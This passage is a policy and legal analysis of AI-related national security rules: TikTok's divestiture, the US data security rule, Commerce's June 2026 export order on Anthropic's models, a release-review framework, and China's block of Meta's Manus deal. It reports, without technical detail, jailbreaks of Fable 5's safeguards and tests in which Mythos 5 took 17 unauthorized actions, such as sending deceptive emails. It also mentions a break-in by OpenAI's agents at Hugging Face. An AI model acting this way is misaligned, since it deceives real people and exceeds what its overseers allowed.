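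These questions may never reach a judge. Congress left it to the president to decide whether a divestiture qualifies, allowed 90 days to challenge a determination in court, and let only the Attorney General enforce the law. The president has ordered the Attorney General to defend that exclusive authority against states and private parties. A later administration could take a different view of the license, but it would have to act against an app with 170 million American users that an earlier president had approved.

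### When retraining changes who made an algorithm

A 2022 law requires federal agencies to keep TikTok off government devices, along with any successor "developed or provided" by ByteDance or a company it owns. In July 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) that the law no longer applies to the American version. The office interpreted "owned" to mean holding a controlling stake, which ByteDance no longer has after the deal. In August the White House budget office withdrew the device ban, according to China Money Network's *TikTok Ban Lifted on US Government Devices Amid Ownership Shift* (2026).

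The headline of Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) mocked the government lawyers' opinion for deciding that "owned" no longer means owned. The lawyers' argument is reasonable, because people rarely describe a small shareholder as a company's owner. The opinion's factual basis is weaker, because it relies on a letter from the venture's own general counsel and does not discuss the license.

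The opinion's reading of the word "developed" could matter more for AI. The lawyers reasoned that ByteDance did not develop the American app, because the venture is retraining the app's most important component. Airbnb could make the same argument about its customized version of Qwen, and Anysphere about Composer 2. If Congress banned "Chinese-developed" models from federal systems, as the House chairmen recommend, contractors could cite the opinion unless the law stated how much retraining changes a model's origin.

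### The Justice Department's data rule

The venture promises in its press release to meet federal "Security Requirements for Restricted Transactions". These come from the Justice Department's data security rule, which is based on the same emergency powers law as the supply-chain rule. President Biden ordered the data security rule in February 2024, partly out of concern that hostile governments could use bulk data to build better AI and then use that AI to exploit the data. The department published the final version in January 2025, and it took effect on April 8.

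The rule limits deals that would give large amounts of Americans' sensitive data to China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or to a "covered person". That term includes companies based in those countries, companies at least half owned by those countries or other covered persons, and foreigners who live there or work for such companies. The rule applies once the total data that one American party has provided to the same recipient over 12 months passes a threshold.

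| Data about Americans | The rule applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Related biological data, such as protein profiles | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as facial images | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Personal health data | 10,000 people |
| Personal financial data | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a device number tied to an account | 100,000 people |

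If a dataset mixes categories, the lowest relevant threshold applies. The rule still covers a deal if the names are removed or the data is encrypted. It sets no minimum for location data from listed sensitive government sites, or for data that a seller markets as being about current or recent federal employees.

What happens above the threshold depends on the kind of agreement:

- **Data brokerage** is banned. It means selling data, licensing access to them or making a similar commercial deal, when the recipient did not collect the data from the people concerned. A hospital can therefore be a data broker under the rule.
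- **Vendor agreements**, in which a covered person supplies goods or services such as cloud computing, are allowed only under federal security requirements.
- **Employment agreements**, including appointments to a board, are allowed on the same terms.
- **Investment agreements**, in which a covered person gains an interest in American real estate or an American company, are also allowed on those terms. The rule leaves out some passive stakes below ten percent.

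Under the security requirements, the American company must control who can reach its systems and use methods such as encryption or masking to keep the covered person from seeing usable data. The rule is stricter for human genomes and related biological data, banning all four kinds of agreement if they give a covered person bulk access to that data.

TikTok's venture shows how the investment category works. ByteDance is a covered person, its stake is too large to count as passive, and it has a director on the venture's board. If the stake gave ByteDance access to the data, the venture would have to meet the security requirements. That requirement probably explains the promise in the press release.

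The exemptions cover ordinary commerce and communication, including personal messages, publications and films, travel, telecommunications, banking and payments, and routine administration within a corporate group. They also cover activities that federal law requires or authorizes. Data for drug approvals and regulated clinical trials are largely exempt, so an American drug company can still run a trial with Chinese partners. An investment can become exempt once CFIUS has imposed its own data security conditions on it, which avoids two sets of requirements for one deal.

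### Medical images, programming problems and chatbots

Of the four sample deals, the data deal is clearly data brokerage if it involves medical images. Suppose an American hospital group licenses scans and doctors' notes from 50,000 patients to a Chinese AI developer. The developer is a covered person, the notes are personal health data, and the number of patients is five times the threshold. The deal is illegal even if the hospital has removed every name and the developer wants the images only to train a model that finds tumors.

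The same hospital could lawfully license scans from 9,000 patients, which may be enough to improve a specialized model. It could license that many patients' scans to each of two unrelated Chinese developers, because the rule counts each recipient separately, but deliberately splitting one sale into pieces would count as evasion.

A second law, the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act, covers some of these small sales. Congress passed it together with the TikTok law in April 2024, according to the law firm Pillsbury. It has no volume threshold, but it applies only to brokers selling identifiable data that they did not collect directly from the people it describes. It would cover a firm that had bought the patients' records from hospitals, but not the hospital itself.

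If the hospital hired a Chinese company to label scans for the hospital's own model, the contract would be a vendor agreement. The hospital could go ahead if it met the security requirements, but meeting them would be hard because the people labeling a scan have to see it.

The rule also restricts sales to foreign companies that are not Chinese. If the buyer is in Singapore, the American seller must make it agree by contract not to pass the data on to a covered person, and must report any breach within 14 days of learning of it. The rule is harder to apply to a Chinese developer's American subsidiary, because a company organized in the United States counts as American unless the department designates it a covered person. The subsidiary could buy the scans, but it would break the rule if it sold its parent access to them.

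The rule can also apply to a finished model. In one of the department's examples, an American company trains a chatbot on bulk personal health data and sells subscriptions worldwide, including to covered persons. The chatbot can reproduce some of the training data when prompted. The department treats the sales to covered persons as banned data brokerage if the company knew, or should have known, that customers could extract the records. By this reasoning, some hosted-access deals and weights licenses fall under the data rule. A developer can avoid the problem by keeping such records out of its training data or by testing whether the model repeats them.

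The Justice Department's rule does not stop an American company from selling a Chinese developer any number of the programming problems in the sample deal, because they contain no sensitive personal data. The problems may help the developer far more than the scans would, and the House chairmen wanted closer scrutiny of this trade. The rule protects the people described in the data but does little to limit the capability that a buyer gains.

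### Compliance without case-by-case approval

No official has to approve a data deal. The company works out whether the buyer is a covered person, whether the data pass a threshold and whether an exemption applies. It can ask the department for an advisory opinion or for a license to do something the rule forbids, though the department expects to grant such licenses only rarely. Companies with restricted agreements have needed a written compliance program and yearly audits since October 6, 2025. Any American who turns down an offer of banned data brokerage must report it within 14 days, so the department can learn who is trying to buy data.

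This approach lets the government regulate a large number of contracts without the queue of cases that Padilla predicted for CFIUS. Companies can also tell before they sign whether a deal is allowed, at least when they know their customers and their data. But officials get no chance to stop a deal that a careless or dishonest company wrongly treats as allowed, and a fine can't undo the training once a Chinese developer has trained a model on the data.

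The civil penalty has the same limit as under the outbound investment rule, and a willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. Until July 8, 2025, the department held back on civil cases against companies that were trying in good faith to comply, and it announced no penalties under the rule by the end of that year. The lack of penalties is weak evidence about compliance, because the audit requirement was then less than three months old and data sales leave little public trace.

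## The June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models

The Justice Department's data rule leaves each company to work out whether its own contract is legal. In June 2026, by contrast, the Commerce Department told the AI developer Anthropic by letter that no foreigner could use two of its models without a government license. The department relied on export controls, so the restriction applied whether anyone was buying a company, a stake or only a monthly subscription. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, and the department lifted the restriction 18 days later.

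### The rule that Commerce dropped in 2025

Before the June 2026 order, Commerce had written only one general rule on exporting AI models, the AI Diffusion Rule, which it published in January 2025, during President Biden's last week in office. No company ever had to follow it. The rule added the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to the list of technology that needs an export license. It exempted closed models less capable than the best open-weight model, since restricting them would do little when anyone could download better ones.

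Companies would have needed an export license to send covered weights to any country, and Commerce planned to refuse most requests. The main exception was for recipients with headquarters in the United States or one of 18 allied countries. Under the sample weights license, a Japanese cloud company could probably have received the model without an export license if it met the security conditions, while Commerce would probably have refused an export license for an Indian one. The rule did not restrict hosted access.

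Commerce said it dropped the rule in May 2025 because it would have "stifled American innovation and saddled companies with burdensome new regulatory ...", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The department also objected that the rule put dozens of friendly countries in a second tier. These objections were mostly about the limits on chip sales, but Commerce also dropped the control on model weights and did not replace it, so a year later its export control list had no entry for a model like Anthropic's.

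### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two products share an underlying model that can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it to defend computer systems. Fable 5 was available to everyone and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking.

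Researchers soon reported jailbreaks, ways of getting around a model's safeguards. On launch day a member of Britain's AI Security Institute said his team had taken a few hours to get Fable 5 to give malicious answers to single questions, and two more days to get it to carry out some malicious multi-step tasks. Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and sells access to its models, had also found a jailbreak. Wheatley (2026), in *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about it.

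David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council of science and technology advisers, said the White House had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix Fable 5 or withdraw it, and that Amodei had declined. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the export controls on the company's reaction to the warnings.

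Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It required the company to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to Bloomberg's account in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic shut both models down that night.

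### Two accounts of the danger

Lutnick's letter did not explain the danger. Officials were reportedly worried that China could gain access to the model's hacking abilities (RANE, *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, gave the fullest official explanation at a House hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). He would not confirm that Jassy had called anyone, and said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

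Anthropic thought the government had misunderstood what Amazon found. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, said the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws, and that the flaws were minor and already known. After two weeks of testing, Anthropic added that several weaker models could find the same flaws. Amazon's report also included one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, which every model Anthropic tried could reproduce, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

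Those results come from Anthropic, which has the most to gain from them, and Commerce has not published its own. Anthropic said that CAISI researchers had tested its safeguards before and after it improved them, and agreed that they were very strong. Anthropic is therefore probably right on the narrow point about Amazon's jailbreak. But the government had a better argument than the one Anthropic answered. Fable 5 was the Mythos model with safeguards around it, so hearing of a small hole in them gave officials reason to wonder about larger ones. Anthropic itself thinks someone will eventually find a jailbreak that works broadly.

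The model did prove hard to control without its safeguards. In tests in July, Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 17 unauthorized actions by Mythos 5 against real people and organizations, such as sending deceptive emails, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). The institute had given the model internet access and switched off important safeguards. The tests are therefore evidence of what the safeguards prevented, but little evidence of whether Fable 5's safeguards were failing in June.

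### Why Americans lost access too

If a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, export law treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign, but a French student in Boston on a visa does.

Anthropic might have been able to block connections from abroad, but that would not have affected the student. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, and the order took effect immediately. Many people also reached Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, or through an employer's account, where Anthropic would have known even less about them. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees as well. The company could eventually have built a passport check, but Americans would then have had to prove their citizenship to use the model.

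This makes nationality a poor basis for controlling hosted access at short notice. Commerce restricted only foreign users, but the result was a worldwide recall, which it had no clear power to order directly. It is unclear whether officials expected that result when they sent the letter.

### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it needs a license for certain exports. The department has sent many of these to makers of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about particular customers in China, so the supplier can still sell to everyone else. The letter to Anthropic instead applied to every foreign user.

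Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds that Lutnick cited. One is a regulation that allows such a letter when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. This regulation offers little support for cutting off users in Canada. The other is the section on emerging technologies that Congress passed in 2018 instead of giving CFIUS power over licenses. That section lets Commerce impose interim controls, even by letter, on technologies the government has identified through an interagency process with public comment. In a June 18 letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the required process. Kessler said in July that there had been no interagency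 review and that an "is informed" letter did not require one.

Lawyers also doubted that Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner types a question into Fable 5, because the user gets an answer but never sees the weights or the code. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, Commerce told companies that letting people use software remotely was not an export. In 2016 it explained that a release has to reveal the technology itself. A bill pending in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors think the department lacks that power now.

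Commerce's best reply is that a foreign laboratory could distill the model through hosted access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with ordinary software. An American company may give a foreigner in the United States the finished version of a program, although a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility does not make sharing the program a deemed export, the possibility of distillation should not make sharing the model's answers a deemed export. The comparison is a good guide to how the rules are written, but it is weaker as an argument about risk, because distilling a model is now routine and reconstructing source code is slow.

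The essay also considers law professor Alan Rozenshtein's suggestion that a single answer from a model could be controlled technology if it contained information needed to build something already on the control list. That theory might apply to an answer that helps someone make a weapon part, but Lutnick restricted the two models as a whole and did not name any controlled item they would help someone build.

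No judge ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn it. The company dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to its law firm in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Congress exempted export control decisions from the usual law on court review of agencies, so a future challenger would have to show that Commerce had exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution.

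### How access came back

On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter allowing Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Their foreign employees could use the model, as could Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable 5 remained unavailable. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time and to tighten the controls again if circumstances changed.

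Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick confirmed the decision himself, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Anthropic kept working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its other American and foreign partners.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but would also make Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, supply computing power for official tests, and help write a common standard for the industry. Unlike the terms of a mitigation agreement, these published promises carry no penalty for breaking them,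 and Anthropic received no safe harbor in return.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump had already started a more regular process. On June 2, a week before Fable 5 came out, he signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide when a model was capable enough to be a "covered frontier model", whereas the 2025 rule used a fixed amount of training computation.

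The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A company could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help officials choose those partners. According to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a May draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14.

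The earlier order's section on the framework states that it does not authorize any mandatory license or preclearance for new models. Ten days later, Commerce demanded a license from Anthropic. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the two actions a stark contradiction. On the text alone they are compatible, because the section disclaims only powers that it might itself create, and another part of the order preserves agencies' existing legal authority. Companies therefore could not rely on the order as a promise that nobody would stop a release.

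### Which models the framework covers

The White House said it finished the framework on time. Officials showed it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies on August 4 but did not publish it. Axios reported that the companies could not scan or photograph the final text and were relying on memory. Most of what is publicly known about it therefore comes from people who were there or heard from them.

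By their account, a covered model is closed, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses a national security risk. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", and it isn't clear how these criteria relate to the NSA's classified benchmark. Officials asked for models that are nearly ready for release. During the review, companies would keep a model in a high-security environment, log everyone who used it and limit their own employees' access. Limiting employees' access could matter a good deal, since developers often use a new model internally for weeks or months before selling it.

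The framework excludes open-weight models for a practical reason, which is that a developer in China would have no wish to please Washington. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework was never the right tool for Chinese models. But the exclusion also covers American open models, so the government has no agreed way to examine them before release, the only time when doing so would help. Some American developers of open models also worry that customers may prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

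Smaller companies may not join a process whose terms they haven't seen, Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports. On September 9 a coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a policy group in Washington, asked the President to publish the framework's text. It was still secret on October 13, when Conner's (2026) *The Many Open Questions* listed points that were still unsettled, including which models the framework covers and whether companies may share models with foreign governments. The sharing question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute tested Fable 5 before its release. The final text also had no procedure for telling the public about incidents, such as a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a website for sharing models.

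### How voluntary it is

OpenAI was the first company to release a major model after the order on Anthropic. On June 26, at the government's request, it limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners whose names it had given to officials. No law required OpenAI to wait, but Anthropic had just lost its best products overnight. OpenAI called the limit a short-term step and said that such a process should not become the long-term default. The administration approved a broad release in early July.

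Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the path in the executive order. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same view in June, arguing that the order set up preapproval in practice. The foundation and the Center for American Progress usually disagree about regulating technology, so their agreement makes the view somewhat more credible.

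The threat is limited, since a second article in Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop a mandatory permit scheme that had no basis in a statute. Commerce's export powers provide some basis, but a developer could still challenge in court whether they cover hosted access. So far every developer has preferred to negotiate, which is understandable because a lawsuit takes months and a model falls behind in about the same time.

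### Compared with reviewing a deal

CFIUS reviews transactions based on who is buying, but Commerce based its order on the model and who might use it, so the terms of Anthropic's contracts were irrelevant. The order therefore covered the sample hosted-access deal, which CFIUS cannot review at all, and would also have covered a license of the weights. It would not have covered the other two sample deals, because one imports a Chinese open-weight model and the other involves training data, not a model.

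| | CFIUS review | The June order | The release framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials examine | A foreign party's purchase | The model and its foreign users | The model, and partners for early access |
| Time | Up to 120 days, longer if the parties refile | Effective the same day | Up to 30 days |
| Finding needed | Credible evidence about the foreign party, before the President can block | Unacceptable risk of military intelligence use | Unpublished |
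| Protection after approval | Safe harbor | None; Commerce may change the terms | None reported |

The case for acting this fast is strongest for a hosted model. Anyone with an account can use it from the minute of release, and a hostile state would need only a working jailbreak. If CFIUS had been able to review Fable 5 starting on June 9, it could have taken until October 7. A mistaken shutdown is also easier to reverse than a mistaken release, because Anthropic could switch Fable 5 back on within a day, but nobody could undo an attack the model had helped plan. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. The Center for American Progress, which distrusts this administration, accepts that the action may have been legitimate.

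Acting quickly also hurt security. The people who lost access to Mythos 5 were using it to protect computer systems, and Axios reported that allies lost some of their cyber defenses as a result. A shorter or narrower order might have avoided much of this. Lutnick could have restricted only users in the countries named in the military intelligence rule, which would have fit his legal authority better and been easier for Anthropic to carry out.

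### Due process, predictability and rivals abroad

Critics of the order object most to how little Anthropic could do about it. The company received no written reasons, and it said officials had given it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. The House members asked Lutnick who could restore access and by what criteria. A company under CFIUS review would know both from the regulations. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, told Politico that the result was an opaque, "almost vibes-based" approval system. He blamed a lack of preparation, saying the administration had not hired the experts the work requires.

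Secret decisions about one company also invite suspicion. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and the two were fighting over the label in court when Lutnick sent his letter. Some observers wondered whether the order was a punishment. The government's request to OpenAI in the same month suggests instead that officials were worried about hacking abilities in general. But without a published assessment, outsiders can't rule out punishment.

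Other developers may be most discouraged that Anthropic got the order despite cooperating. Anthropic, the US government and other testers had spent thousands of hours in total testing Fable 5's safeguards before release. None of the framework's reported terms would prevent another such order after a 30-day review. Commerce could reduce the uncertainty without a new law. Mayer Brown suggests that it use the 0Y521 category, the fast temporary control that IBM's Christopher Padilla recommended to Congress in 2018, to publish the technical features that worry it. Kessler expects more rules on releasing frontier models, though he told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

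If Kimi K2.7 could do what Amazon had made Fable 5 do, the order kept foreigners away from an ability they could download from a Chinese company. It still kept them away from any other abilities a better jailbreak might have released, and Anthropic says no other model matches Mythos 5 in those. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that delays and restrictions could gradually help Chinese developers sell competing models abroad. There is no good measure of this yet, and an 18-day interruption is too short to have made many customers switch. But a foreign company choosing a model now has to consider that the Commerce Department can cut off a hosted American one within hours, while a Chinese model on the company's own servers will keep running.

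## China's block on Meta's purchase of Manus, and its own export rules

In 2026 China used one of its powers to keep AI technology from leaving the country and moved to widen another. In April the government ordered the American company Meta to give up Manus, a company whose AI agent does tasks such as research and coding. In October it proposed new export rules for AI technology that would cover some licenses even when no company is being bought.

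### How a Chinese investment review works

China's current rules for reviewing foreign investment on security grounds took effect in January 2021. An office in the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the main economic planning agency, handles the cases. According to *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026), foreign investors must file before investing in military sectors or taking control of a business in certain other important fields, including energy, finance, internet services and "key technologies".

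The Chinese rules are broader than the American ones. The Chinese office can review new businesses that foreign companies build from scratch, which CFIUS cannot. The Chinese rules also treat an investor as having control if it can materially influence a company's decisions, staff, finances or technology, a lower threshold than the American test of power to decide important matters. An ordinary license would probably still fall outside the review, because the rules cover investments.

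Officials take up to 15 working days for a preliminary review, 30 for a general review and 60 for a special review, which they can extend. They can clear the investment, attach conditions or prohibit it. If the investor has already completed the deal, they can order it to sell what it bought and restore the situation before the deal. Nobody can appeal the decision, so the parties have to make their case, change the deal or withdraw before officials decide.

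### From Beijing to Singapore to Meta

Xiao Hong, the founder of Manus, set up a Beijing company in April 2022, and its engineers developed the early version of the product. The founders added a Singapore company in about 2023. Manus came out in March 2025 and soon raised $75 million in a round led by the American firm Benchmark, according to a legal analysis published by Chambers. In mid-2025 the company moved its headquarters and most of its Chinese staff to Singapore. By December it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, and more than $100 million in annual recurring revenue.

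Meta bought Manus on December 29, 2025, for a reported $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta promised Manus would have no continuing Chinese ownership and would stop offering its services in China. Those promises suited Washington, but to Beijing they could look like the last step in taking a Chinese product abroad.

On January 8 the Ministry of Commerce said it would help assess whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on technology exports, outbound investment and data transfers, among others. In March the authorities called Xiao and his chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing and then stopped them from leaving the country, according to Reuters reporting cited by Quartz (2026). The Wall Street Journal described the travel restriction as guidance, not a formal ban, and the ministry said it was not aware of the matter. Meta said the deal was legal and that it expected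 a good outcome.

On April 27, the NDRC published a single-line decision that prohibited the foreign investment and told the parties to withdraw from the deal, according to the translation in Crellin's *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (2026). OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) reports that the NDRC gave no reasons and did not name Meta, and that the decision came less than a month before President Trump's planned visit to Beijing. It was the first time China had publicly used this review to undo a cross-border AI deal.

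### How Beijing claimed a Singapore company

On paper, an American company had bought a Singaporean one. Chinese law covers foreigners who invest in China "directly or indirectly", and the NDRC relied on its security review powers without explaining how they applied. The clearest hint is that it prohibited the acquisition of the "Manus project", not of shares in any particular company. The analysis in Chambers infers that officials saw a single product, technology and team that had begun in China, and did not care which company owned them by the time of the sale.

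*Steering the Ship*, by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, offers a more detailed theory. The founders moved their algorithms, data and research team abroad without the approvals that outbound investment, technology exports and data transfers require. In the firm's view, those assets therefore still belonged to a Chinese enterprise, and Meta acquired them indirectly. The firm adds that the move to Singapore did not itself trigger a security review, because a Chinese founder still controlled Manus afterward.

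This theory depends on Manus having needed certain approvals, and no authority has publicly found that it did. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) points out that the export list then in force had no entry for AI agents or large language models. If the founders could lawfully send the technology to Singapore, it is harder to say that the technology never left China, though they may still have lacked permission to move data or money.

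The two law firms also disagree on whether the original Chinese company still exists. Morgan Lewis writes that the founders dissolved it, while Zhong Lun writes that they disbanded the Chinese team but the Chinese companies still exist. Zhong Lun drew on company registration records, so it is more likely to be right. A surviving Chinese company would make Beijing's claim look less unusual.

Morgan Lewis thinks Beijing used its investment review because its export rules lacked a relevant entry. Under the review, officials had to identify only a threat to national security, not a controlled technology, and they could order the parties to undo a finished deal.

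Zhong Lun argues that Washington would do the same if a Chinese company indirectly bought an American AI startup. That is true if the startup still operates in the United States. If its founders had moved everything abroad before the sale, CFIUS would have trouble finding a US business to review. In the TikTok case, CFIUS's jurisdiction depended on ByteDance's purchase of an American business.

The Chinese office did not have to say which concerns it relied on in blocking the deal, so lawyers have had to guess. Zhou lists the loss of AI technology, data and skilled people, and what looked like an attempt to evade Chinese rules. Morgan Lewis adds that a successful sale would have given other founders an example to follow. Zhong Lun is the most direct about competition, arguing that Manus would have filled a gap in Meta's products "at China's own cost". Losing a promising company to a foreign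 rival would not obviously meet the American standard for blocking a deal.

### Undoing a finished deal

By the time of the order, Meta had owned Manus for four months and had combined the two companies' operations, according to O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026). Former Manus employees were working in Meta's Singapore offices. In June, Meta cut Manus off from its data systems and told its own staff to stop using the product, while Manus's founders sought $1 billion to buy the company back, according to Stan's *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (2026).

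In the end a group of former investors paid $2 billion. Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026) names the Chinese internet company Tencent and the venture firms ZhenFund and HSG among them. Benchmark, the largest shareholder before the sale to Meta, did not take part. Tencent acquired Benchmark's former stake and became the largest shareholder.

Manus' *A Note to Our Users* (2026) told some users that, as part of the separation from Meta, the company would delete everything they had generated since the acquisition. They had until August 23 to back up their data, lost access for two days, and could then restore it. On September 1 Manus announced that it was independent again, with its founders still in charge.

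The order took Manus away from Meta but did not fully restore the earlier situation, because a Chinese company replaced an American one among Manus's owners. The order also cannot undo what Meta's engineers learned while working with the Manus team, which was probably the part of the deal that mattered most to Beijing. Manus did not return to China either, and it stores its data in the United States and Singapore.

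### The export list, from 2020 to 2026

China regulates technology contracts under a separate system. The commerce and science ministries keep a catalogue of technologies that are banned from export and technologies that need an export license. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* translates the version now in force into English. Selling intellectual property or licensing its use can count as an export, so the government can refuse a licensing deal even when no foreigner is buying a company.

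In August 2020, two weeks after President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, the ministries added technology for pushing personalized information to users based on data analysis to the export control list. This covers recommendation algorithms, so ByteDance now needed Beijing's permission to sell TikTok's algorithm abroad or license it, as it later did to the American joint venture. The same entry covers some speech and AI interface technology, but only if it was designed specifically for Chinese or the languages of China's minorities.

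Beijing began to consider broader controls in 2026. In July, Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and other developers to discuss licenses for both closed and open models, and tougher criminal penalties for distilling Chinese models (FDD, *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector*, 2026). On October 16, the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 related to AI and the rest to medicine and solar power (商务部, 2026).

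The draft would ban exports of large models trained on what China classes as "core data", and of high-performance agents built for defense, critical infrastructure or core government functions. It would also ban exports of technology that uses AI to write and mutate malicious code. A large model would need an export license if its developer trained it on "important data", a less sensitive class, or if its core technology met any one of these conditions, according to a Chinese magazine article, 南风窗's *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026):

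- training took at least 10^26 computing operations;
- the model has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's ten most capable.

The first condition uses the same number as the American rule on model weights that the Trump administration dropped in 2025. The third uses a ranking, which, unlike a compute threshold, stays current as developers get more capability from less training. But rankings differ from one test to another, and a developer can't know when a rival's release will push its own model out of the top ten.

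The export rules set separate conditions for AI agents. One covers an agent that can split a task into a chain of 20 or more steps, with at least 80 percent accuracy in dividing the work and 90 percent success on the parts. Another covers an agent that can choose among 200 or more outside tools with 90 percent accuracy. Developers choose their own tests to measure these abilities, so two companies with similar agents could reach different conclusions about whether they need a license.

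Part of the system took effect on October 16. A Chinese company must now register before it exports a listed technology, giving the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected value. This requirement applies to selling the technology, licensing it for use abroad, and any change that puts its owner under foreign control. It also covers exports that were already under way. The public comment period closed on November 15, and the registration requirement lasts until the final catalogue takes effect.

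### Licensing weights abroad and selling access

The ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to the outside. *商务部：对于纳入限制类的人工智能技术开展海外本地化部署 属于技术出口管理范围* (第一财经, 2026), a financial news article, reports how the ministry's spokesman applied the test to common business practices. *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (央视新闻, 2026), from the state broadcaster, reports his description of how open releases are treated.

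| What the developer does with a restricted model | Treatment once the draft is final |
|---|---|
| Sells access through a website, an app or a programming interface | Not an export |
| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | An export, but an automatic license may be available |
| Publishes the weights for anyone to download | Automatic license for the release; no control once the technology is public |
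| Licenses unpublished weights to a foreign company | An export that needs an ordinary license |

Suppose a Chinese developer has a closed model with more than two trillion parameters and wants to license the weights to a cloud company in Malaysia. It has to register the deal now, and it will need a license once the catalogue is final. This is the reverse of the sample weights license, since Beijing would examine the deal before the weights left China. If the developer had already published the same weights, it could sign the contract without registering it or getting a license.

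That exemption covers much of what Chinese developers offer. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max exceed the parameter limit, but the draft would not restrict their open versions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and ranks in the top ten, is also exempt because anyone can download it. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is over the limit and closed, so it would need a license. American companies that build on published Chinese weights can therefore keep doing so, although Beijing could later use the automatic license to add conditions to future releases.

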